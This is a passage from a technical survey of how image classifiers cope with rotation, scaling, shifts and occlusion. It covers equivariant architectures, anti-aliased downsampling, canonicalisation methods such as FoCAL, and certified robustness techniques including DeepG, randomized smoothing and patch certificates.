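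Training on the two changes one after the other erased what the network had learned first. Training on both together preserved some of each but reduced accuracy on the original pictures to 54.6%. A curriculum that starts with milder changes gave the best balance. In the version in the table, the maximum rotation rose from 120° to 150° and then 180°, while the pixel limit rose from 2 to 4 and then 8. All three scores were better than with training on both at full strength, but the network was still far less accurate on rotated pictures than one trained on rotations alone.

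The conflict grew gradually as either kind of training became stronger. Kamath and colleagues also found that the average distance from a test picture to the nearest decision boundary shrank as the range of training rotations grew, so a smaller pixel change was enough to push the picture across it.

They support the experiments with a theorem about simplified data. Each example has one reliable number, which has the same sign as the label with probability $p$ and which neither rotation nor a small attack can reverse. It also has many weak clues, which together identify the label very accurately but which an attack can reverse all at once. If a classifier is right on a share $1-\eta$ of the attacked examples, its accuracy on rotated ones is at most

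$$\frac{\eta\,p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, a classifier that is right on 95% of attacked examples can be right on at most 45% of rotated ones. But a classifier that uses only the reliable number is right on 90% of both. The theorem therefore allows good scores on both tests, though it rules out near-perfect scores on both. For real photographs, the limit depends on how reliable their most stable features are.

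The experiments show a trade-off for particular networks and training methods, and the curriculum's gains show that the training method caused part of it. The experiments also rotate images through full turns, which many applications don't need. A network that only has to handle a slightly tilted camera can train on a much smaller range of angles and would probably lose less of its resistance to pixel changes.

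## Can the architecture, or a step before classification, provide stability?

Data augmentation leaves a network free to learn any solution that keeps the average loss low. A designer who wants a guarantee can instead restrict the network's layers so that their outputs must change in a fixed way when the image rotates. Another method, canonicalisation, leaves the network unchanged and turns each image to a standard view before classifying it.

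### One filter in four orientations

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and records how well the filter matches at each position. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) introduced group convolution, which also applies rotated copies of the same filter. For quarter-turns, the layer uses four copies, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

Suppose the four copies give the responses (3, 1, 0, 2) at the centre of a picture. If someone turns the picture by 90°, the copy at 90° meets exactly the pattern that the upright copy met before, so it now gives 3. The other responses also move on by one place, and the last returns to the front:

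$$(3, 1, 0, 2) \;\to\; (2, 3, 1, 0).$$

This is equivariance, with $M_g$ a cyclic shift that works for every picture and filter. The maximum is 3 before and after the turn, so it is invariant. Away from the centre, the responses also move to a new place in the grid, but averaging over all positions removes that difference.

Each filter in a later layer takes all four orientations as input, and turning the filter by 90° also shifts those orientations by one place in their cycle. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies this design to microscope images of tissue and combines the four orientations only in the last layer. Taking the maximum earlier would lose the angles between parts, as with the butterfly's wings. For example, if an edge filter responds with (3, 0, 0, 0) at one place, a response of (0, 3, 0, 0) at another means that the two edges are at right angles and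 may form a corner, while a second (3, 0, 0, 0) means that they are parallel. The maximum is 3 at both places in either case, so it can't distinguish the two arrangements.

The guarantee covers only quarter-turns. After a 45° turn, none of a filter's four copies lines up with the pattern, and covering each additional angle requires another copy of every filter.

### Every angle with a few filters

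Worrall and colleagues cover all angles with finite computation by restricting the shape of the filters. At distance $r$ from the filter's centre and in direction $\phi$, the filter has the value

$$W_m(r,\phi) = R(r)\,e^{i(m\phi+\beta)}.$$

Training sets the profile $R$ and the offset $\beta$, while the designer chooses the whole number $m$, called the rotation order. Turning the picture by $\theta$ multiplies the filter's response, a complex number, by $e^{im\theta}$. Over one full turn, the response therefore goes around a circle in the complex plane $m$ times, as the feature vector $(\cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$ did in the earlier example, but here every filter has this behavior built in. When $m=0$ the response doesn't move, and for any $m$ its magnitude stays the same.

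The orders of successive filters add up, so a filter of order 1 followed by one of order −1 gives an invariant output. But the network must not add responses of different orders. If an order-0 response and an order-1 response both equal 1 for the upright picture, their sum is 2, but after a half-turn it is $1 + (-1) = 0$, so the length of the sum depends on the angle. Worrall and colleagues therefore keep each order in a separate stream, and their non-linear steps change only the length of a response. The mathematics assumes continuous pictures. On a pixel grid, the network has to blur each layer's input before sampling it, and the equivariance is only approximate.

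### Size, stretching and occlusion

The four responses can cycle because a full turn returns a picture to its starting position, but enlarging a picture never returns it to its original size. Suppose a layer has copies of a filter at 80%, 100% and 125% of its normal width, with responses (1, 3, 2). If the picture becomes 25% wider, the responses shift to (?, 1, 3). The 2 is lost, and the first response is a new value that the layer had not computed before. If that value is 5, the maximum rises from 3 to 5.

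*Riesz feature representation* (Barisin, Angulo and colleagues, 2024) describes further difficulties with sampling sizes in this way. The range is limited, since a picture can't show details smaller than a pixel or objects larger than the frame, and the samples need adjusting whenever the picture's size or resolution changes. The paper instead uses the Riesz transform, which handles all sizes with one operation. It treats the picture as a sum of waves and multiplies each by a factor that, apart from a constant, is $u_1/\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the wave's frequencies across and down. A companion transform has $u_2$ on top. A wave with frequencies (3, 4) has the factor 0.6. Doubling the picture's size halves the frequencies to (1.5, 2), and the factor is still 0.6. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed stable up to four times the size used in training.

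Uneven stretching breaks this property. Doubling only the width changes the frequencies to (1.5, 4) and the factor to 0.35. Using sampled copies of each filter also takes a lot of computation, because width and height can stretch independently. Seven widths and seven heights require 49 copies per filter, and values still drop off the ends of both ranges.

Occlusion has no inverse, so it doesn't fit architectures built around invertible transformations. Suppose a classifier gave any picture exactly the same scores with or without a 56-pixel grey square covering part of it. If two pictures differ only inside one such square, covering it makes them identical, so their scores must already have been the same. A 224-pixel picture consists of 16 such squares, so one could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a bus one square at a time without changing the scores. The classifier would therefore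 give every picture the same scores. A useful classifier can tolerate occlusion only where the visible part still identifies the object, which depends on what the picture shows.

### Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that trained convolutional networks fall well short of shift invariance. Sliding a filter across a picture should make a network equivariant to shifts, and averaging over positions at the end should make it invariant. They tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with changes too small for people to see, and did not search for harmful shifts as an attacker would. Moving the crop by one pixel changed ResNet-50's answer for 6% or 14% of the photographs, depending on the published version of the network. When they shrank the photographs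 to 100 pixels, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, the figures were 20% and 29%.

The cause is aliasing from downsampling, as in the earlier example of the one-pixel stripes. A layer that keeps every second position is equivariant only to shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further such layer doubles that multiple. InceptionResNetV2 reduces the grid by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

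Azulay and Weiss found that these networks had learned to ignore small shifts mainly in typical photographs, although training on randomly cropped photographs should have taught them to do so more generally. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer when a test picture's features were very similar to those of training pictures, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least similar pictures.

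### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding positions. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows how to combine this with max-pooling, a common step that keeps the largest value in each small block. Without blurring, max-pooling the row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) in pairs gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which average 0.5. If the row shifts by one pixel and wraps around, pooling gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which average 1.

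Zhang splits the operation into two steps. The layer first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, which loses no positions. It then blurs the result and keeps every second value. The two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). They still differ at every position, but both now average 0.75.

In ResNet-50, the strongest blur tested made the network 2.1 percentage points more likely to give the same answer for two different shifts of an ImageNet photograph. All the blurs raised accuracy, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring removes information. Blurring also reduced how often the answer changed between successive frames, from 7.9% to 6.9%, on short clips in which a photograph gradually changed through rotation, scaling, tilting, noise or blur.

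Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found a more limited improvement. With shrunken photographs on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They explain this with an example in which blurring and downsampling a single bright point gives (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0), depending on its position. Both add up to 8, so a sum over positions is invariant. But if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. Blurring therefore can't prevent the aliasing that later non-linear steps cause.

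*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves exact invariance by choosing which positions to keep. A layer that keeps every second position can keep either the odd or the even ones, and this layer keeps the set with the larger values. In Zhang's row, the overlapping maxima are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the layer always keeps a set of four ones, however far the row shifts. The tests used shifts that wrap around, as in this example. When a real camera moves, new content enters at one edge, and the guarantee no longer applies.

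Leaving out downsampling entirely also works. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10. Shifting an image did not change its output at all, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary network, at roughly 80%. For large photographs, however, this approach would require too much computation.

Subsampling can also disrupt group convolution. In a row of five positions, keeping every second one leaves the first, third and fifth, and a half-turn maps this set onto itself. In a row of four, it leaves the first and third, which a half-turn moves to the fourth and second. Subsampling then discards different values from the rotated image than from the original, which breaks the exact cycle of responses.

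### Turning the picture upright first

Canonicalisation gives each version of a picture a number, called its energy, and passes the version with the lowest energy to the classifier. With a set of transformations $G$ and an energy $E$, the steps are

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t\in G} E(tx), \qquad \text{answer} = f(t^*x).$$

Suppose that turning a picture by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives the energies (5, 2, 7, 6). The program turns it by 90°. If the picture had arrived already turned by 90°, the energies would have been (2, 7, 6, 5), and the program would have left it alone. The classifier receives the same picture both times, so it must give the same answer.

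This works for any group. Applying every $t$ in $G$ to the turned picture $gx$ produces the pictures $tgx$, and as $t$ runs through the group, so does $tg$. The candidates are therefore the same as those for $x$, and the same one has the lowest energy, unless there is a tie. The argument requires that the transformations be invertible and that the search cover the whole group. If the program searches only eight angles, 45° apart, a photograph tilted by 20° has no upright version among its candidates, and the nearest is 20° off.

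The argument for invariance holds for any energy, even one that measures the brightness of the top left corner. But with that energy, the classifier would receive photographs at arbitrary angles and get many of them wrong. Even with a good energy, a 6 and a 9 that is the same shape upside down become the same picture and get the same label.

### FoCAL

Singhal and colleagues' method, FoCAL, was partly inspired by human mental rotation. It combines two energies taken from large models that have already learned what ordinary pictures look like, and it needs no training of its own.

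The CLIP energy uses the similarity between the picture and a caption for each class:

$$E_{\text{CLIP}} = \alpha\cdot\text{mean}_k\, s_k - \beta\cdot\max_k s_k,$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in most experiments. Similarities of (0.30, 0.20, 0.10) give 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, while (0.22, 0.20, 0.18) give 0.09, so the program prefers the view in which one class stands out. That class may still be wrong.

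The other energy comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the picture, asks the generator to predict that noise, and measures the error:

$$E_{\text{diff}} = \text{average of } \|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2 \text{ over several noise levels}.$$

The diffusion model should predict the noise added to an image better when the image is of a familiar kind. In a test, the CLIP energy alone identified the right orientation 68.9% of the time, the diffusion energy alone 82.7%, and a weighted sum of the two 89.5%.

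For eight rotations, the program tries them all. For changes with several continuous settings, such as colour shifts, it uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the energies measured so far and chooses the next settings to try based on that model. This typically finds a good solution in 50 to 100 attempts.

### FoCAL on rotated photographs

Singhal and colleagues compared FoCAL with PRLC, a 2023 method that trains a network to choose the view. On three sets of small photographs for which PRLC had been trained, FoCAL was 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate on rotated pictures. They then used ImageNet, turning each test picture by a random multiple of 45°.

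| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | No canonicalisation | PRLC | FoCAL | Correct angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, upright | 73.3 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50, turned | 49.0 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| ViT, upright | 79.4 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| ViT, turned | 58.8 | 60.5 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| CLIP, upright | 77.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| CLIP, turned | 67.0 | 69.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

PRLC was not trained on ImageNet, so its scores measure how well it transfers to new data rather than how well a canonicaliser trained for the task would do. For speed, FoCAL used only the CLIP energy in all these rotation tests.

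ResNet-50's results with FoCAL show that an answer can be invariant but wrong. Accuracy is nearly the same for upright and turned photographs, but upright ones lose 8.9 points because FoCAL sometimes turns them away from upright. If a share $q$ of photographs arrive turned, FoCAL gains $13.4q$ points and loses $8.9(1-q)$, so it helps ResNet-50 only when $q$ is above 40%. The threshold is 35% for the vision transformer and 22% for CLIP.

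Averaging predictions over transformed copies was less accurate than FoCAL when CLIP classified CIFAR-10 pictures (82.8% against 93.7%). In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, augmentation nearly matched FoCAL. Accuracy on rotated pictures was 72.0% with augmentation, 72.1% with FoCAL and 73.2% with both. Augmentation also adds no computation after training.

Trying eight rotations takes about eight times the computation of a single CLIP prediction, and 0.47 seconds per picture on the graphics card used. Adding five diffusion steps for each rotation would raise this to about 56 times the computation of a single prediction. Processing the rotations in parallel can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

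### FoCAL on new viewpoints

For changes of viewpoint, FoCAL uses a program called TRELLIS to generate a 3D model from one picture, then renders the model from up to 60 directions. The guarantee of invariance doesn't apply here, because TRELLIS has to generate the hidden side without any view of it.

On rendered objects from the Objaverse-LVIS collection, FoCAL raised accuracy for the hardest of 36 viewpoints from 12.0% to 61.6%. Averaging the predictions for its ten best-ranked views raised this to 71.3%. Ten random views reached 63.7%, slightly more than FoCAL's single best view. Much of the benefit therefore comes from seeing the object from other sides, even when those sides are chosen at random.

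The results on real video frames warrant even more caution because Singhal and colleagues selected frames in which the classifier gave the correct class a probability below 0.3 or 0.5.

| Accuracy on selected frames | Below 0.3 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Random in-plane rotation | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| One fixed view from TRELLIS | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| FoCAL | 49.5% | 55.3% |

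FoCAL gains 43.8 points in the first column, but a random rotation gains 33.1. The frames were chosen because the classifier failed on them, so almost any change could correct some of its errors. The fairest measure of FoCAL's choice of view is its lead over the fixed view, which is 3.6 points on 1,504 frames and 1.9 points on 1,865. Each picture took 13.3 seconds, nearly half of it spent generating the 3D model.

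### Newer ways to choose the view

Lindner and colleagues replace FoCAL's outside models with the classifier's own features. They tested about twenty measures of how unusual a picture looks compared with the training data. The best generally used distance in feature space, such as the average distance to the nearest training pictures of the predicted class. Feature distance raised ResNet-50's accuracy on SI-Score's rotated objects from 48.0% to 60.7%, while an energy based on the class scores raised it only to 48.3%. In an earlier experiment by Gogulapati, feature distance was worse than confidence at picking out mistakes. That task differs from canonicalisation, which only needs to compare versions of the same picture, not different pictures.

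To limit the damage to upright pictures, their program changes a picture only if its score exceeds a threshold, and accepts the new version only if the score improves. On handwritten characters and 3D shapes, this preserved most of the accuracy on untransformed inputs and much of the gain on transformed ones. However, the threshold means the program is no longer exactly invariant, because it may leave a slightly tilted picture as it is but turn a strongly tilted copy upright.

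Their tests on characters and sketches combined rotation with shearing and scaling, so they are the closest of these experiments to a test of stretching. Retraining worked far better than canonicalisation in these tests. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, a network trained with augmentation classified 82.1% of the transformed characters correctly, compared with 56.1% for canonicalisation without retraining. On digits the scores were 98.7% and 89.8%. A score of 98.7% would be impossible if handwritten 6s and 9s were exact rotations of each other.

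*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that FoCAL's choice of view need not be continuous in the input. If the upright and upside-down versions of a picture have energies of 2.00 and 2.01, a faint change in the pixels can reverse their order, so that FoCAL turns the picture by 180°. The paper proposes a different energy that makes the whole classifier continuous.

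Work on other kinds of input shows why the choice of transformation matters. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) rotates 3D point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface, using only the scores that the deployed model returns. Rotating a point cloud in depth loses no points, so the rotation can be undone, unlike the same rotation in a photograph. *SAVLA* (2026) canonicalises a robot arm's camera images. The camera views the table at an angle, so turning the scene on the table also changes the apparent proportions of the objects. Rotating the image about its centre doesn't undo this change, so SAVLA applies a perspective correction instead.

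### Does built-in equivariance still help with more data?

In tests by Lindner and colleagues, equivariant networks scored slightly higher than ordinary networks trained with augmentation, with 83.9% versus 82.1% on transformed EMNIST characters and 87.8% versus 83.9% on rotated 3D shapes. The equivariant networks also trained on transformed examples, so their advantage is in addition to the benefit of augmentation. But the datasets were small, and building in a symmetry helps most when a network has few examples to learn it from.

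Training on more data may provide much of the stability that the architecture would otherwise guarantee. The transformers that Gruver and colleagues measured were about as equivariant to small shifts as convolutional networks of equal accuracy, although the transformers' design enforces equivariance less. The same can't be assumed for large rotations, since DINOv2 did badly after a quarter-turn despite its very large training set.

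Azulay and Weiss raise the opposite concern, that guaranteed invariance may lower accuracy when most photographs follow the same conventions. In an ordinary photograph, the sky is at the top and people stand upright, and a classifier that ignores orientation can't use either fact. An equivariant encoder can keep that information if the last layer doesn't pool over orientations, but then the classifier's answer is no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the image is rotated.

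## Can stability be proved?

Equivariant layers build a guarantee into the network. For an ordinary classifier, one can instead try to prove, one picture at a time, that the answer stays the same over a range of transformations. For a rotation by up to 30° either way, such a certificate establishes that

$$f(R_\theta x) = f(x) \quad\text{for every } \theta \in [-30°, 30°].$$

### Why testing many angles isn't a proof

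Testing a classifier at every whole degree of rotation can miss errors at the angles in between. The ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues failed at scattered angles, so it could pass at 12° and 13° and still fail at 12.4°. A finer grid makes the gaps smaller but doesn't close them, so a grid search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and for which a proof succeeds, gives a lower bound, because a proof may fail even when the classifier is right at every angle in the range.

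Testing amounts to a proof when the number of possible pictures is finite. If the program rounds each position to the nearest pixel instead of blending neighbours, the rotated picture changes only at certain angles, so every version can be tested. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) reports that one such method needed 714 seconds per ImageNet picture to cover rotations of up to 2°. With blending, every angle gives a slightly different picture, so they can't all be tested.

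*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid with a global optimisation method that looks for the worst combination of transformations. It takes a few seconds on average for ResNet-50. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width. Such a search proves stability only if it also bounds how much worse any untested combination could be.

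### Bounding every pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents a system called DeepG. For each pixel, DeepG first looks for two straight lines that enclose the pixel's brightness at every angle in the range.

Their example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the digit turns through 45°. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best line below these five points is $1.07 - 0.90\,\theta$. It is a valid lower bound at all five angles but not over the whole turn, because at $\theta = 0$ it gives 1.07 and brightness cannot exceed 1.

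To repair the line, DeepG computes a limit $L$ on how fast the gap between the line and the true brightness can change with the angle. One test in the middle of an interval of width $w$ then bounds the gap across the whole interval, because the gap can't grow by more than $Lw/2$ between the middle and either end. The program keeps splitting intervals until the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.02. It finds that the line is up to 0.08 too high and lowers it by 0.10, to $0.97 - 0.90\,\theta$, which holds at every angle. An ordinary grid test has no such limit, so it can't rule out a failure between the angles it checks.

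A constant minimum and maximum for each pixel would be simpler, but would lose the connection between pixels. Suppose two pixels both have brightness $\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and a unit in the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that uses only these constant bounds has to allow for anything from −1 to 1. Bounds that are linear in $\theta$ preserve the fact that the pixels brighten together.

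A second program, the verifier, passes the bounds through the network layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The bounds usually get looser at each layer, so a proof can fail even when no harmful rotation exists. Proofs succeed more often when the range is divided into smaller pieces. On MNIST, DeepG certified 86% of pictures with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces.

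DeepG needed a lot of computation to be precise. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a version that needs far less because it replaces DeepG's step-by-step optimisation with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once.

| Rotation | Correct without rotation | Certified | Time per picture, DeepG | Time per picture, Super-DeepG |
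|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
| TinyImageNet, up to 5° | – | 18% | – | 3.7 s |

Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics card. Each row is based on only 100 test images, so a figure of 65% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) takes the opposite approach, using the constant minimum and maximum but dividing the range into very small pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to suit this method, it certified 63% of pictures against rotations of up to 10° using pieces of 0.0002°, taking about a second per picture. On a network without that training, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found that the method certified at most 23%, while Super-DeepG reached 65%. Crude bounds can therefore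 work well if the network is trained for them.

### Turning a vote into a radius

The other main route treats the network as a black box. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of a picture, as Engstrom and colleagues' voting method does, and derives a certificate from the result. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier's single answer. Fischer and colleagues draw the alterations from a normal (Gaussian) distribution of rotation angles with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up $p_B$, the vote has the same winner after any rotation smaller than

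$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 10°$, $p_A = 90\%$ and $p_B = 10\%$, the radius is $5° \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 12.8°.

This number comes from the least favourable case, in which the network gives the top class at every angle below 12.8° and the runner-up at every angle above it. The angles of 90% of the copies are below 12.8°, which gives the stated shares. Turning the picture by 5° centres the copies' angles on 5° instead of 0°, and the top class's share falls to 78%. With a turn of 12.8° the top class wins exactly half the copies, and with a larger turn it loses. No other arrangement of the network's mistakes makes the top class lose votes faster.

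In practice the program has to estimate the shares from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius it can certify. If 50 copies all agree, one can be 99% confident only that the true share is at least 91%, which gives a radius of 13.5° with $\sigma = 10°$. If 200 copies all agree, the radius is 20°. Because the shares are estimates, these certificates have a small chance of being wrong, unlike those from bound propagation.

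### Two small rotations don't make a large one

The formula assumes that turning a picture by $\gamma$ and then by $\beta$ is the same as turning it once by $\beta+\gamma$, which isn't true on a pixel grid. Turning a picture twice by 15° blends its pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from turning it once by 30°. A network could give the two versions different labels, and the argument about shifted angles would no longer hold.

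Fischer and colleagues compute a bound $E$ on the Euclidean distance between the two versions, then make the classification insensitive to differences up to that size by adding random noise to the pixels of each rotated copy many times and taking an inner vote on the results. The same radius formula applies, with pixel noise in place of angles. On CIFAR-10, they used $E = 0.55$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 97% of the noisy versions had to agree. They used 200 rotated copies and 15,000 noisy versions of each, so one tiny photograph required three million classifications, which took nearly six minutes.

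With a separate error bound for each test picture, they certified 90% of MNIST digits and 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures against rotations of up to 30°. They also certified 16% of ImageNet pictures, but only against an attacker who tries random angles, because bounding the blending error for all angles would have taken too much computation. The vote may be much more stable than the proofs can show. In a test without the inner vote, and so without a certificate, voting raised a standard ImageNet network's accuracy under the worst of 100 random rotations from 56% to 76%.

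Blending also means that turning back a picture that arrives already rotated doesn't restore its original pixels. A certificate for the rotated picture may therefore not cover the original, even if its radius includes the angle needed to turn the picture back. Fischer and colleagues instead compute bounds on every original that could have produced the rotated picture. For 81% of MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, they could prove that the classifier gives the rotated digit and its unseen original the same label.

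### Covering the orbit with small balls

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses random parameters for changes such as brightness and blur, but not for rotation and scaling. For rotation and scaling, the program picks a series of fixed angles or sizes, adds pixel noise to the picture at each one, and computes a radius $R$ within which the vote is stable. It then computes a bound $M$ on the pixel distance from any picture in the range to the nearest one in the series. If $M < R$ and all the votes agree, the certified balls cover the whole stretch of the orbit. As in DeepG, a limit on the rate of change means that a finite number of tests is enough to compute an $M$ that holds for every angle.

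| | Rotation, certified | Uniform scaling by up to 30%, certified | Usual time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% (up to 50°) | 97.2% | under 100 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% (up to 30°) | 58.8% | under 200 s |
| ImageNet | 30.4% (up to 30°) | 26.4% | 200–2,000 s |

The ImageNet results were the first of their kind to cover every angle in the range, but the smoothed network classified only 46.2% of unrotated pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network, because pixel noise makes photographs harder to recognise. Halving the noise raised the smoothed network's accuracy on unrotated pictures to 55.6% but lowered its certified accuracy under rotation to 9.8%, because the certified balls became too small.

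When Li, Rimanic and colleagues searched for harmful rotations, the smoothed network got 37.8% of the pictures right, so its true worst-case accuracy must lie between 30.4% and 37.8%. The ordinary network scored 37.0% in the same search, and under scaling it beat the smoothed one by 49.8% to 36.4%. Someone who wants the most correct answers on moderately resized photographs might reasonably prefer the ordinary network, even though it has no certificate.

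The program also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, to avoid sudden changes at the corners. This removes about a fifth of a square photograph before it reaches the network.

### Stretching

The scaling results don't cover a change of aspect ratio, because both TSS and Super-DeepG scale width and height by the same factor. Super-DeepG's closest result is for shearing, where it certified 69% of CIFAR-10 pictures for a network that got 72% right without shear. The shear range was −2 to 2, presumably in percent, since a shear factor of 2 would push the top row completely out of the frame.

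The mathematics extends to widening a picture by a factor $a$ while shortening it by the same factor, because successive stretches add up in $\log a$. In the ideal case, random values of $\log a$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a vote of 90% to 10% would give a radius of 0.128, which covers stretches that make the picture up to 13.7% wider and 12% shorter. A real certificate would also have to account for blending and for content lost at the sides.

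Two more general methods include stretching as a special case. *DeformRS* (Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) extends smoothing to deformations that can move every pixel separately. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend DeepG's pixel bounds to the changes a moving camera produces in the image of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. They also found that standard benchmark networks are systematically vulnerable to these changes.

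### Certificates against a patch

How hard it is to prove stability under occlusion depends on what may cover the picture. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes an occluder of one colour from one whose pixels can each take any value. A program can test every possible position of a square of one known colour and size, but if the square can contain anything, there are far too many possibilities to test.

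Patch certificates cover the harder case. *MRCert* (2026) defines the set of pictures they have to cover as

$$x' = (1-P)\odot x + P\odot x',$$

where $P$ is 1 inside a square of limited size and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The square can be anywhere and contain anything, including a pattern designed to deceive the network, so the certificate also covers any natural occluder that fits inside it. Most methods either vote over small regions or mask out the patch.

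*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) describes a voting method in which the classifier labels small parts of the picture separately, and each label counts as one vote. For example, a picture 32 pixels wide has 32 overlapping vertical strips that are 4 pixels wide, including those that wrap around the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 of them. If the classifier labels 26 strips "cat" and 6 "dog", the patch can change the result to 18 against 14 at worst, so "cat" is certain to win. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a tie. The program counts every strip, so it needs no random sampling.

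This method certified about 57.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against a 5×5 patch, with about 83.8% accuracy on untouched ones. The best earlier method had certified 30.3%, with 47.8% accuracy. On ImageNet the many separate predictions take a lot of computation, as *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out, though vision transformers reduce it. Like a BagNet, a classifier that is given only one strip at a time can't compare distant parts of an object.

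*PatchCleanser* (2021) keeps the full picture and works with any classifier. It slides a mask over the picture in steps, choosing the mask's size so that at least one position is sure to cover the whole patch. The proof requires the classifier to give the right label for the clean picture under every single mask and every pair of masks. If this holds, the procedure finds the right label whatever the patch contains:

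1. The program classifies the picture under each mask. The mask that covers the patch leaves no trace of it, so this prediction must be right. If all the predictions agree, they are therefore all right.
2. If they disagree, the program takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask in turn. For a mask that gave a wrong label, one of the added masks covers the patch and brings back the right label. The wrong label therefore can't win unanimously, and the program rejects it.
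3. If the right label was in the minority, the mask that covers the patch gives it unanimously in this second round, and the program returns it. If no minority label passes, the program returns the majority label, which must then be the right one.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. This loses far less accuracy than the rotation certificates did, but the patch is small, about 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture. To cover it wherever it appears, a 6×6 grid of masks would need masks 64 pixels wide. Two of these already hide up to 16% of the picture, and a larger patch would require larger masks.

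Natural occluders often exceed these limits. Kassaw and colleagues tested people and models on objects that were more than half hidden, and a wire fence spreads across the whole picture rather than one small square. A certificate can also fail abruptly at its limit. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that PatchGuard, another defence, guarantees nothing against patches even slightly larger than the size it was designed for.

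### Stable answers can be wrong

A certificate can prove that an answer is stable even when the answer is wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything, for example, could be certified over any range. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers by comparing them with known labels, but a user with a new photograph has no label. *MRCert* states that its theory concerns robustness and assumes that the original answer is right.

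That assumption matters even for systems that merely raise an alarm when a patch might have changed the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) examined 8,751 ImageNet pictures that a classifier got wrong without a patch. One existing method certified none of them, and another certified one.

A certificate also doesn't show that people would still agree with the label throughout the range. Tramèr and colleagues showed this for changes in brightness by altering images of digits. Rotation certificates can have the same fault, because the studies apply one limit to every image in a dataset, regardless of what it shows.

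For patches, the problem depends on the size of the object. If a boat occupies less than 2% of a photograph, a patch within the permitted size can replace it with a buoy, and a certificate would then guarantee the wrong label.
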